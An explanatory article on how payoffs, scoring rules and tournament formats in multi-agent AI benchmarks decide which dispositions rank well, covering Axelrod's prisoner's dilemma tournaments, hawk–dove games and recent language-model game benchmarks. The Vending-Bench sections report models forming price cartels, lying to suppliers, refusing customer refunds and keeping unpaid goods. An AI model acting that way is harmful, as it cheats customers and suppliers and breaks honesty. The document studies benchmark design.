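# How scoring rules in multi-agent AI benchmarks decide which dispositions look successful

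## Multi-agent benchmarks and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A multi-agent benchmark is a test in which AI models play games with one another, or work side by side in a simulated environment, and researchers rank them by the results. Most other AI benchmarks give a model a fixed list of questions with known answers and score it by the share it gets right, so its score doesn't depend on what other models do. A multi-agent benchmark has no answer key, and a model's score depends partly on who else is playing. In poker, for example, a bluff that wins a hand against a cautious opponent loses it against a stubborn one.

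Researchers turned to games partly because fixed tests were becoming less useful. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Kaggle's platform for matches between language models, notes that the leading models now score near the maximum on many tests, which makes them hard to tell apart, and that test questions can leak into the text models learn from. Games stay challenging for longer because the opponents improve too.

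Besides chess and poker, current benchmarks use four main kinds of game. In matrix games, each player chooses from a short list of moves, and a table shows what each player receives for every combination. Language models play three of these games, the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken, in *M3-BENCH* (2026). Last-survivor games remove players one at a time. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven models confer in private, make their case in public and vote each other out, and the eliminated players then choose the winner. In social-deduction games such as Werewolf, players with secret roles lie to the group, which tries to work out who is lying. In simulated markets, models run competing businesses, such as the rival vending machines in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

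Opponents affect scores more in some benchmarks than in others. *SocialGym* (2026), which introduces a set of 18 games, recomputed each model's rating, a strength estimate based on wins and losses, using only its matches against the top three models on the leaderboard, then the middle four, then the bottom three. The ratings changed little. But in the final vote of *Agent Island*, Murphy found that models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own provider than one from another company, so a model's measured skill may depend on who sits on the jury. SocialGym's check also sorts opponents only by strength. Two equally strong opponents can treat a player very differently, and the prisoner's dilemma shows how much this difference alone can change a score.

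### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will choose. The game then gives each of them a payoff in points. The usual values come from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose computer tournaments made the game famous. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod labels the four payoffs T, R, P and S:

| A player's own move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
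|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

In a single-round game, defection dominates, meaning that it scores higher whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns none. But both players can reason this way, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

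The exact payoffs matter less than whether they meet two conditions. They must run in the order T, R, P, S from best to worst, and R must exceed the average of T and S (2.5 here), so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. This makes it a mixed-motive game, because each player would like to exploit the other, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Chess, by contrast, is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses.

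Repetition changes the calculation because a player who remembers the last round can respond to it. A tit-for-tat player, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over 200 rounds against this opponent, a player who always cooperates earns 3 points a round, or 600 in total. A player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining 199, or 204 in total. Defecting therefore earns 2 points more than cooperating in the first round, but 2 points less in every later round.

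If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because there are no later rounds to affect. Each can then expect the other to defect in the last round whatever happens in the one before, so neither has a reason to cooperate in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning fails when the players do not know when the game will end. Game theorists usually model this uncertainty with a continuation probability, a fixed chance after each round that another one follows.

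A strategy in the repeated game is a complete rule for what to do after any history of play. The five below are common in research on the game. *Overview of past Tournaments*, part of the documentation for Axelrod-Python, a software library that re-creates such contests, gives the standard definitions of grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. The last three columns show each strategy's total points over 200 rounds against each of three opponents.

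| Strategy | Rule | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | 1,000 | 200 | 204 |
| Tit for tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move | 600 | 199 | 600 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for good | 600 | 199 | 600 |
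| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperates first; repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3, changes it after earning 1 or 0 | 600 | 100 | 600 |

Always defect scores the highest against an opponent that never retaliates and by far the lowest against tit for tat. Tit for tat and grim trigger are reciprocators, meaning they cooperate with cooperators and retaliate against defectors. Against always defect, they score only one point less than they would by defecting from the start. Win-stay lose-shift does worse against always defect because it cooperates again every second round.

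Axelrod proves that when future payoffs matter enough, no strategy is best regardless of what the other player does. The best reply to a player who always defects is to defect every time, but the best reply to grim trigger is never to defect, and no strategy can do both because they require different first moves.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Because nobody could derive a best strategy from theory, Axelrod held a contest. Game theorists from five disciplines submitted 14 programs to the first tournament, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Axelrod added RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. Each entry played matches of exactly 200 rounds against every other entry, RANDOM and a copy of itself. The ranking used total-points scoring, which orders players by the sum or average of their own payoffs, regardless of whether they outscored any particular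 opponent.

Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest program entered and came first with an average of 504 points a match. Two programs that always cooperate with each other get 600 points each, and two that never cooperate get 200.

The top eight entries were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that never defected first, except perhaps in the last couple of rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points. None of the other entries was nice, and the best of them scored 401. Most of this lead came from games between nice programs, in which both cooperated almost to the end and scored about 600 points each.

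Defecting first often lowered a program's own score more than expected. JOSS played like tit for tat, but it defected 10 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated. In one match against tit for tat, JOSS's first such defection, in round 6, set off a long exchange of alternating retaliation. After another in round 25, both programs defected for the rest of the match. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236, far short of the 600 that each could have scored.

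Axelrod sent the full analysis to everyone who wanted to enter a second tournament, which he described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). There were 62 entries from six countries, plus RANDOM, for a total of 63 programs. Each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so no program could be written to exploit a known ending. Although anyone could have entered tit for tat, only Rapoport did, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) has since reproduced the tournament.

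Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Niceness kept it out of needless conflicts. Retaliation mattered because some entrants had written programs to exploit opponents that didn't retaliate. TESTER, for instance, defected in the first round to test its opponent's response. If the opponent retaliated, TESTER cooperated and then played tit for tat. Otherwise, it went on to defect every other round. Forgiveness meant that tit for tat punished a defection only once, so cooperation could resume. Clarity helped because a simple rule made it easier for other programs to detect that cooperating with tit for tat raised their own scores.

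These explanations concern two particular tournaments. Researchers who later re-analyzed data from the first found that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoff values. Axelrod recognized part of this problem and tested tit for tat in six altered versions of the second tournament, each with a very different mix of programs. Tit for tat won five and came second in the other.

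Axelrod also simulated what would happen if people kept holding the tournament and entrants moved toward whatever had worked. All the programs began in equal numbers. After each round of play, each program left copies in the next generation in proportion to its score. In this kind of evolutionary tournament, successful strategies multiply and unsuccessful ones disappear. Axelrod called it "ecological" because no new strategies could enter along the way. The mix of strategies can change in much the same way without biology, when people learn from experience, imitate someone who is doing better, or lose their positions to rivals with better methods.

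Copying changes the mix of opponents, so a program that does well at first can later fail. HARRINGTON was the only program in the second tournament's top fifteen that was not nice. It earned its points by exploiting weaker programs, and its share of the population grew for about 200 generations. But the programs it exploited were dying out, so its score fell, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct. By then tit for tat had the largest share and was still growing faster than any other program. A single ranking at the start would have placed HARRINGTON eighth out of 63 without showing that it would die out.

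### Disposition and skill

A player's score in these games reflects both its skill and its disposition. Skill is how well it pursues its aim, for example by calculating odds, remembering what has happened or spotting a trap. A disposition is a stable tendency in how it treats others, such as cooperating first, retaliating or exploiting. Chess between two language models tests skill almost exclusively, since the players have nothing to cooperate on. In *Game Arena*, a model even loses the game if it fails four times in a row to produce a legal move. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both moves are always legal and easy to make, so differences in score come largely from how the players treat each other.

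DOWNING, another program in Axelrod's first tournament, was among the more sophisticated entries but did poorly because of how it opened. It used the play so far to estimate how likely its opponent was to cooperate after each of its possible moves, then chose the move with the best estimated long-run payoff. But it started by assuming that opponents would not respond to its moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. Many opponents punished it, and it finished tenth. Axelrod found that the same program with a more optimistic starting assumption would have won by a large margin. Strictly speaking, only a belief would have changed, but opponents would have faced an equally sophisticated program that did not open by defecting.

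A language model's instructions can set part of its disposition in advance. *Game Arena* instructs every model playing poker to maximize its expected winnings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that a model might otherwise reasonably play to protect its bankroll or to entertain, and its results would then misstate its strength. Their Werewolf prompt instructs models to put the team's victory ahead of their own survival. These instructions are sensible for measuring skill, but they mean the results reveal little about how a model would behave with its aims left open. *M3-BENCH* instead grades social behavior itself. Only one of its three scales applies to fixed programs, and on that scale tit for tat scores 79 out of 100 in the prisoner's dilemma and always defect scores 61.

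In a simulated market, skill is much harder to separate from how a model treats its rivals. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which one model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, handling stock, prices and difficult suppliers, which is mostly a matter of skill. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, also runs a version with rivals. According to its description, quoted in Futurism, the machines all stand at the same location, which leads to price wars. In the contest that Vending Times reported, three models could email one another under pseudonyms and soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182. The balance alone doesn't show how much of that came from good stock-keeping and how much from the way the model dealt with its rivals.

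The rules can also make the same disposition help at one stage and hurt at another. Murphy notes that aggressive play in *Agent Island* may help a model survive the early rounds but risks alienating the eliminated players, who decide the final. If the last survivor won automatically, with no jury, that disadvantage would largely disappear and aggression would look like a better way to play, even though the models had not changed.

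Anyone who builds a multi-agent benchmark has to choose the payoffs, how to turn them into a ranking, which opponents each model meets, and how long matches last. Axelrod used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, ranked entries by total points, and made matches long enough for retaliation to lower a defector's score. More than half of the entries in his second tournament were nice. Other choices can favor other dispositions. These choices matter more when people use the scores to decide which models to copy or how to train the next ones, because a disposition that wins under one set of rules may then spread and change the opponents that later models face.

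## Setting the payoffs

A benchmark designer must first decide what each outcome of the game is worth to each player. This choice limits which dispositions can succeed, whatever ranking method comes later. If cooperating never earns a player anything, no ranking based on the game's payoffs can place cooperative players first because they cooperated.

A quick way to see whether a game lets players gain together is to add up their payoffs in each possible outcome. In chess, a win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point to each side, so the total is always 1. A game with a fixed total is effectively zero-sum, so two chess players cannot both raise their scores. In the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, the total is 6 points when both players cooperate, 5 when one exploits the other and 2 when both defect. Two players who switch from both defecting to both cooperating therefore gain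 4 points between them in every round.

Cooperation can still help in a zero-sum game with more than two players. Two poker players, for instance, can work together to take a third player's chips. But their alliance doesn't increase the total number of chips, and if the game allows only one winner, they eventually have to compete with each other.

### Hawk–dove and the price of a fight

In a mixed-motive game, the payoffs also affect how much aggression a group of players will sustain. The standard illustration is the hawk–dove game, which grew out of 1973 work by John Maynard Smith and George Price on why animals often settle disputes without serious injury. The game of chicken has the same structure.

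Two players compete for a prize worth V points. A hawk fights for it, while a dove shares it or gives way. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured and losing C points.

| A player's own move | Other player is a hawk | Other player is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 on average | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Suppose that players meet at random and that whichever strategy scores better becomes more common. If a share p of the players are hawks, a hawk averages p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V points per encounter, and a dove averages (1 − p)V/2. The two averages are equal when p = V/C. When hawks are rarer than this, they meet doves often enough to score better than them, but when hawks are more common, they injure one another so often that doves score better. The population therefore settles with a share of V/C hawks, as long as an injury loses a player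 more points than the prize gains.

With a prize of 2 points, lowering the injury cost from 10 to 4 has these effects:

| | C = 10 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff to a hawk that meets a hawk | −4 | −1 |
| Stable share of hawks | 20% | 50% |
| Share of encounters in which two hawks fight | 4% | 25% |
| Average payoff per player per encounter | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A smaller penalty for injury makes players more aggressive, and here it also leaves them worse off. If everyone were a dove, each would average 1 point per encounter. Injuries reduce this average by 0.2 points when each one subtracts 10 points, but by 0.5 when each subtracts 4, because fights become about six times as common.

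If C is less than V, playing hawk scores higher whatever the other player does, and the payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma. If C is zero, the two players' scores always add up to V, so the game is zero-sum. The players' only shared interest is therefore in avoiding the damage from fighting.

The same change can reverse a benchmark ranking even when no player changes its behavior. For example, in a tournament of four hawks and six doves, each player meets every other player once, with a prize of 2 points in each encounter. A dove earns 1 point from each of the five other doves and nothing from the hawks. A hawk earns 2 points from each of the six doves and gains or loses points in its three encounters with other hawks.

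| Injury cost | Average total for a hawk | Total for a dove | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Doves |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | Hawks |
| 0 | 15 | 5 | Hawks |

The V/C result depends on players being unable to tell their roles apart. If one player arrives first in each encounter, everyone can follow the rule "fight if first, give way if second". Nobody gets hurt, and a player who takes each role equally often averages 1 point per encounter, as in a population of doves. No one can gain by breaking the rule alone. So a benchmark that tells players who arrived first may produce less fighting than one that hides it, even with the same payoffs.

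### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

The stable share of hawks depends on the ratio of the prize V to the injury cost C, so a prize of 20 and an injury cost of 100 still give 20 percent. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number should not change what a rational player does. For example, always cooperating against tit for tat earns 600 points, and always defecting earns 204. Multiplying the payoffs by 100 raises those scores to 60,000 and 20,400, but always cooperating is still the better choice of the two.

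This holds only for a player who cares about nothing but points. Suppose a player counts breaking a promise as a loss of 10 points. With Axelrod's payoffs, exploiting a cooperator earns 2 points more than cooperating in one round, so the player keeps its promise to cooperate. If a designer multiplies the payoffs by ten, the gain is 20 points and the player breaks its promise.

Language models are sensitive to the scale of payoffs. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 games of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. Each game lasted ten rounds, which the models knew in advance. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and gave the outcomes as penalties to minimize. Each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0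 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also ran every version in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish.

The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the scales, averaged over languages and instructions.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
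|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

Some gap between a model's lowest and highest rates would appear by chance, so the researchers shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. Gaps as large as the real ones almost never appeared for any model. Grok has both the lowest and the highest rate of any model, so a benchmark that ranked these models by cooperation could put it last or first, depending only on the units.

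Changing the size of the penalties moved the models in different directions. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes. GPT also became more cooperative as the penalties grew, while Qwen became slightly less so. The combined rate for all five models hides much of this difference because it varied by only 15.4 percentage points. The biggest changes came among the smallest penalties, which were fractions.

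The effect of scale also depended on the language. For every model, the gap between its lowest and highest cooperation rates was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and for four of the five models it was largest in English. The prompts differed in wording as well as language. The Chinese and Arabic ones listed penalties but told the models to maximize a reward, so the results don't show a cultural difference.

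The results for the "cooperative" and "selfish" instructions are stranger. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative instruction, as expected, and the instruction made little difference to GPT. Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every scale. For Qwen, the difference was 91 percentage points at the two smallest scales and 68 points at the others. Han and colleagues checked that the game's scoring worked as intended, but that check doesn't show whether the models understood the dilemma. Some of the recorded cooperation may therefore be confusion about which option was which.

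The researchers suggest several possible causes, including how models represent decimals, the companies' different training methods, and parts of the prompt that stay the same while the numbers change, but the experiment can't show which are responsible. Three of the five models are small, low-cost versions, so larger ones may respond differently. The results are still a good reason to run a benchmark at several payoff scales before describing a model as cooperative.

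The scale of the payoffs also matters when people or programs copy successful strategies, because larger payoffs increase the selection pressure even if the game is otherwise the same. In one common model of imitation, the chance that one player copies another depends on the difference between their scores. With the settings that Han and colleagues used in their main simulation, a player who is 2 points behind has a 55 percent chance of copying the player ahead. If every payoff is 100 times smaller, the chance is almost exactly 50 percent, so copying is close to random. If every payoff is ten times larger, the chance rises to 88 percent.

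Han and colleagues simulated this process with four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift. All four survived at the smallest scales, but always defect took over almost completely at the largest. In each of the 80 combinations of settings they then tried, always defect had a larger share at the largest scale than at the smallest. The language models, taken together, instead defected less as the penalties grew. The two results don't conflict, because the models were not copying one another. But they mean that a model's cooperation at high stakes is poor evidence of what would spread if people selected models by score.

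Some forms of copying don't depend on the scale of the payoffs. In Axelrod's simulation, each program left copies in proportion to its score, so multiplying all the scores by ten would not have changed the outcome.

### What current benchmarks pay for

#### Royale: survival

Royale is a battle game from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to AI models. Language models fight on a small map until one is left. *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reports the results of 30 games played by eleven models. They could pick up weapons, armor, healing items and cars, while a shrinking zone pushed them closer together. The models knew one another only by letters. Between games, each could edit two files, one describing its own character and one holding notes on the game, so its disposition could change from one game to the next.

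Only the last survivor wins, so there is one win per game however many fights take place. A model that dies in a reckless early fight scores nothing, and so does one that hides until it finishes second. In hawk–dove terms, a model that loses a fight loses its chance of the prize but receives no further penalty. A model can stay out of fights while the others eliminate one another. It can also form a temporary alliance, but two allies can't share the win, so both score nothing if they keep the peace indefinitely.

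These rules do not necessarily favor the model that attacks most. GPT 5.4 had the most kills, 38, but won only two games, while Grok 4.1 Fast won 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept inviting the others to team up and telling them where it was, yet it won five games, about twice what an even split among 11 models would give. (Liang puts GPT 5.4 second on the leaderboard, but Claude had the second most wins.) Thirty games are too few to say much about the difference between five wins and two. But the choice of payoff clearly mattered, because GPT 5.4 would have come first with the same play if the game had awarded a point for each kill. The models might well have played more aggressively under that rule, too.

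Tiny AI Arena, a battle game for AI models, rewards killing directly. Each kill gives the attacker health and extra moves, which make the next attack easier. A model that avoids fighting gives up these advantages and may later face opponents that have them.

#### Blood on the Clocktower: lying on one side, finding the truth on the other

In other games, the payoffs reward deception instead of force. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes a test based on Blood on the Clocktower, a social-deduction game similar to Werewolf. The evil players, one of whom is the Demon, know who their teammates are, but the good players don't know who is on which side. Everyone votes each day on whom to execute, and the Demon secretly kills someone each night. The good team wins by executing the Demon, and the evil team wins by killing off the good players first.

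Patel ran 386 games, each between a good team made up entirely of copies of one model and an evil team made up entirely of another. GPT-6 Astra earned the highest rating, which implied that it would beat Claude Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier, in about 92 percent of games.

The two teams' interests are completely opposed, while teammates win or lose together, so the game rewards both loyalty and deception. In one match, GPT-6 Astra controlled the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon was pretending to be the Investigator, a good character who receives clues about who is evil. An evil teammate offered to be accused by the Demon, because its power would still help the team after it died. The Demon accused the teammate, and the good players executed it. One of them then used a power that revealed the dead player's true role. This confirmed the accusation, so the good team trusted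 the Demon for the rest of the game and lost.

A good player can win by sharing accurate information and reasoning well about it, but an evil player who answered every question truthfully would expose the Demon. A model that refused to lie would therefore lose rating points however well it reasoned. If it played both sides equally often and won 70 percent of its games on the good team but none on the evil team, it would win 35 percent overall and rank below a model that won half its games on each side.

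A model can't earn a top score peacefully either, because even the good team has to execute someone to win. A high rating shows that a model can deceive other models when a game requires it, but not how often it would lie if it could also succeed by being honest.

#### Vending-Bench Arena: money

A model can succeed honestly in Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' vending machine test. Each model starts with $500 and tries to finish with as much money as it can. The total they can earn isn't fixed, because a price war can reduce what all of them earn.

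A simplified example shows why the models might agree on prices and then break the agreement. Suppose two machines sell cans that cost $1 each to stock, and 100 customers will each buy one can from the cheaper machine. If both charge $2, they split the customers and make a $50 profit each. If one cuts its price to $1.80, it sells all 100 cans and makes $80, while the other makes nothing. If both charge $1.80, they make $40 each. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping the price at $2 is the cooperative move. However, a model that reliably cooperates with its rivals in this way is fixing prices at the customers' expense, and the ranking does not measure the effect on customers.

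Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers four Arena games between three models, along with six runs in which each model had the market to itself.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

All three made less money when they competed. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, as its solo results would suggest. The $164 gap between the other two is too small to mean much after four games.

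Andon Labs lists $11,182 as Claude Opus 5's average balance when playing alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and the Vending Times report both wrongly present it as the result of competitive play. Opus 5 therefore can't have earned this money through the way it treated rivals, though the balance may partly reflect how it treated suppliers and customers.

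Every dollar adds equally to the final balance, whether a model earned it by choosing good products or by lying. In one solo run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00. The new supplier matched the false price. On 1,000 cans, that lie would save $350, and the scoring would not deduct any of it. Refusing a refund to a customer with a faulty product also leaves more money in the account.

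Misconduct varied from model to model, and the models that misbehaved more did not always earn more. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times and refused each time, though it still lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for.

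GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, never lied, and it has the highest solo average, $15,515. In an earlier Arena contest, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who asked and quoted real prices to its suppliers, though it did take part in price cartels. It made more money than Claude Opus 4.7, which invented quotes and paid no refunds. These results show that a skilled model can reach a top score without deceiving anyone. They don't show that honesty raises the score, since GPT-6 Astra might have made even more by lying.

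### Changing a game so that peace can score

A designer who wants peaceful play to succeed can change what the game rewards and leave most of the other rules alone. In 2023, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues introduced an early example for language models called Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. In the standard game, seven European powers negotiate, form alliances and fight over territories called supply centers. Each center supports one army or fleet, and a player wins by capturing more than half of the centers. Alliances are useful, but when one player wins, all the others lose.

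In the new version, players earn welfare points each year for every supply center that is not supporting a military unit. A player's score is its total after a fixed number of years, and capturing most of the map no longer wins the game. A power with five centers and five units earns nothing that year. With only two units, it earns three points a year, or 30 over ten years. If every power arms fully, all score zero, so the players now share an interest in disarming.

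Conquest can still raise a player's score, because an undefended neighbor is easy to invade and each captured center can produce more points in later years. Mukobi and colleagues found that the best language models of the time achieved high total welfare when they played one another but were easy to exploit. The new payoffs gave players a reason to keep the peace, but the models still needed some way to deter or punish an attacker.

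Later benchmarks create the same tension in other settings. In GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues published in 2024, five language models share a resource such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. If each model catches 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake is full again the next month. If each catches 20 tons, no fish remain and nobody can fish again. Restraint yields more fish over a year, but in any month each model can increase its own catch at the others' expense. Most of the models tested that year exhausted the resource, and even the best model sustained it to the end in fewer than 54 percent of runs.

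## Turning payoffs into a ranking

Each player ends a match with a payoff. A benchmark designer needs a scoring rule to turn the payoffs from many matches into a ranking of players, and different rules can produce opposite rankings from the same matches.

Suppose four programs enter a small tournament. Two play tit for tat, one plays grim trigger and one always defects. Each meets the other three once, for ten rounds, with Axelrod's payoffs. The first three are reciprocators, and when two of them meet, they cooperate throughout and get 30 points each. When the defector meets a reciprocator, it gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. The reciprocator gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the others, for a total of 9. Each reciprocator finishes with 30 + 30 + 9 = 69 points, and the defector with 3 × 14 = 42.

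Under total-points scoring, the reciprocators share first place and the defector comes last. Under match-win scoring, the defector comes first because it beat all three opponents 14 to 9, while the reciprocators only drew with one another. Giving some credit for draws, as chess and soccer do, doesn't change this order.

| Scoring rule | Each reciprocator | Always defect | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
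| Total points | 69 | 42 | Reciprocators |
| Match wins | 0 | 3 | Always defect |
| Chess scoring (win 1, draw ½, loss 0) | 1 | 3 | Always defect |
| Soccer scoring (win 3, draw 1, loss 0) | 2 | 9 | Always defect |

Soccer leagues adopted the 3–1–0 rule to discourage draws. In this tournament, the draws are the matches in which both players cooperated, so the rule discourages cooperation.

Chess scoring also turns the prisoner's dilemma into a zero-sum game for a player that cares only about that score. A match that ends with 30 points each is a draw, and so is one that ends with 10 points each, so two players can't both raise their chess scores by cooperating.

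### Why tit for tat never outscores its opponent

When both players make the same move in a round, they get the same payoff. A player gains on its opponent only by defecting while the opponent cooperates, which changes the gap between their scores by 5 points. The final gap is therefore 5 points times the difference in how many times each player defected.

Tit for tat defects only to copy a defection from the round before, so it can't defect more often than its opponent. It answers every defection except one made in the last round, so it loses by 5 points if the opponent defects in that round and draws otherwise.

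Always defect, by contrast, never loses a match, however few points it earns, because no opponent can defect more often than it does. Grim trigger can win a match if its opponent defects once and then returns to cooperating, because grim trigger keeps defecting and earns 5 points a round until the end.

### Axelrod's first tournament, ranked by wins

In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) tested whether Axelrod's results would hold under a different scoring rule. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol Rapoport, who submitted tit for tat.) Using the scores from the first tournament, they counted how many opponents each entry had outscored, excluding its match against its own copy.

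Tit for tat fell from first place to last, with no wins. Even RANDOM, which came last on points, ranked higher because it had one win, against tit for tat, by 442 points to 441.

Rapoport and colleagues say that an entry called FE, which was 11th on points, had the most wins, with 12. But in the match scores they print, FE has 10 wins and JOSS, the program that played tit for tat but occasionally defected, has 12. The ranks they list fit these counts. The table uses the wins counted from the match scores, and its last column shows the results of a further test, described below.

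| Entry | Rank on points | Average points | Match wins | Rank on wins | Two-stage tournaments won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 | 504 | 0 | 15 | 11.0% |
| T&C | 2 | 500 | 11 | 2 | 30.0% |
| S&R | 6 | 478 | 10 | 3 (tied) | 24.8% |
| FE | 11 | 328 | 10 | 3 (tied) | 0% |
| JOSS | 12 | 304 | 12 | 1 | 0% |

Many of JOSS's wins were as narrow and low-scoring as its win over tit for tat. For example, it beat T&C by 214 points to 213, whereas steady cooperation would have earned it about 600 points but no win.

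Across all 15 entries, the rank correlation between points and wins was −0.103, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). With so few entries, a value this close to zero is no evidence of a relationship. Niceness separated the top eight entries from the rest on points but made little difference to wins. The nice entries averaged five wins each and the others six.

A larger tournament in 2004 gave a clearer result. Its 223 programs played the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, but random errors sometimes changed a player's move. Rapoport and colleagues calculated a rank correlation of −0.45 between points and wins, so the programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer points.

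### Tournament formats and kingmakers

The last column of the table comes from a test of the tournament's format. Axelrod used a single round robin, in which every entry meets every other. Many sports add a second stage, as in the soccer World Cup, which starts with small groups and sends the best teams from each into a knockout, where losing a match eliminates a team.

A knockout decided by match scores would favor the defector in the four-program tournament, since it beats every program it meets. Rapoport and colleagues tried a milder change that kept total-points scoring. They divided the 15 entries into three groups of five, sent the top scorer in each group to a final round robin, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible groupings.

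Tit for tat won its group in 42.1 percent of cases, more often than any other entry. But it won only about a quarter of the finals it reached, and so only 11.0 percent of the tournaments. T&C won 30.0 percent and S&R 24.8 percent. Splitting the entries into five groups of three gave broadly similar results.

The new format changed which program won far more than which disposition won. The eight nice entries took 99.7 percent of the victories, and the finals between them were extremely close. In one example, S&R beat both tit for tat and another nice entry by a single point.

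S&R and T&C gained this edge at the very end of a match. Suppose a program cooperates with tit for tat for 198 rounds and then defects in the last two. It gets 5 points and then 1, the same 6 points that it would have earned by cooperating twice. Tit for tat gets 0 and then 1, so it finishes with 595 points to its opponent's 600. Those are exactly the scores that both programs recorded against it. The late defections earned them nothing extra, but they took 5 points from a rival. (Among nice entries only, S&R's total was still just 4 points ahead of tit for tat's, out of nearly 4,800.)

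In the original tournament, the nice entries scored almost the same against one another, so their order, with tit for tat first, depended on how they did against the rest. Axelrod found that two of the other entries, DOWNING and GRAASKAMP, largely determined who came first even though they did poorly themselves, and he called them kingmakers.

Tit for tat scored 597 points against both DOWNING and GRAASKAMP, and no other nice entry came close to that against both. T&C scored 601 against DOWNING but only 310 against GRAASKAMP, and S&R scored 200 and 319 respectively. Without DOWNING and GRAASKAMP, the published scores would put tit for tat eighth, behind all the other nice entries.

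Rapoport and colleagues object that a player's success in such a tournament depends partly on matches between other players. Those matches affect the player's rank but not its total points. They also affect a ranking by wins, so the objection isn't a reason to prefer one rule over the other. It matters more in practice that a narrow lead on points may come from one or two unusual opponents.

The format of a contest also affects how language model agents rank. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest in *Concordia*, a simulated environment where agents deal with mixed-motive social situations. The agent that won the final had ranked only fourth by Elo rating. The order of the leading agents also changed when the organizers ranked them with methods borrowed from voting.

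### When the size of the payoffs decides the winner

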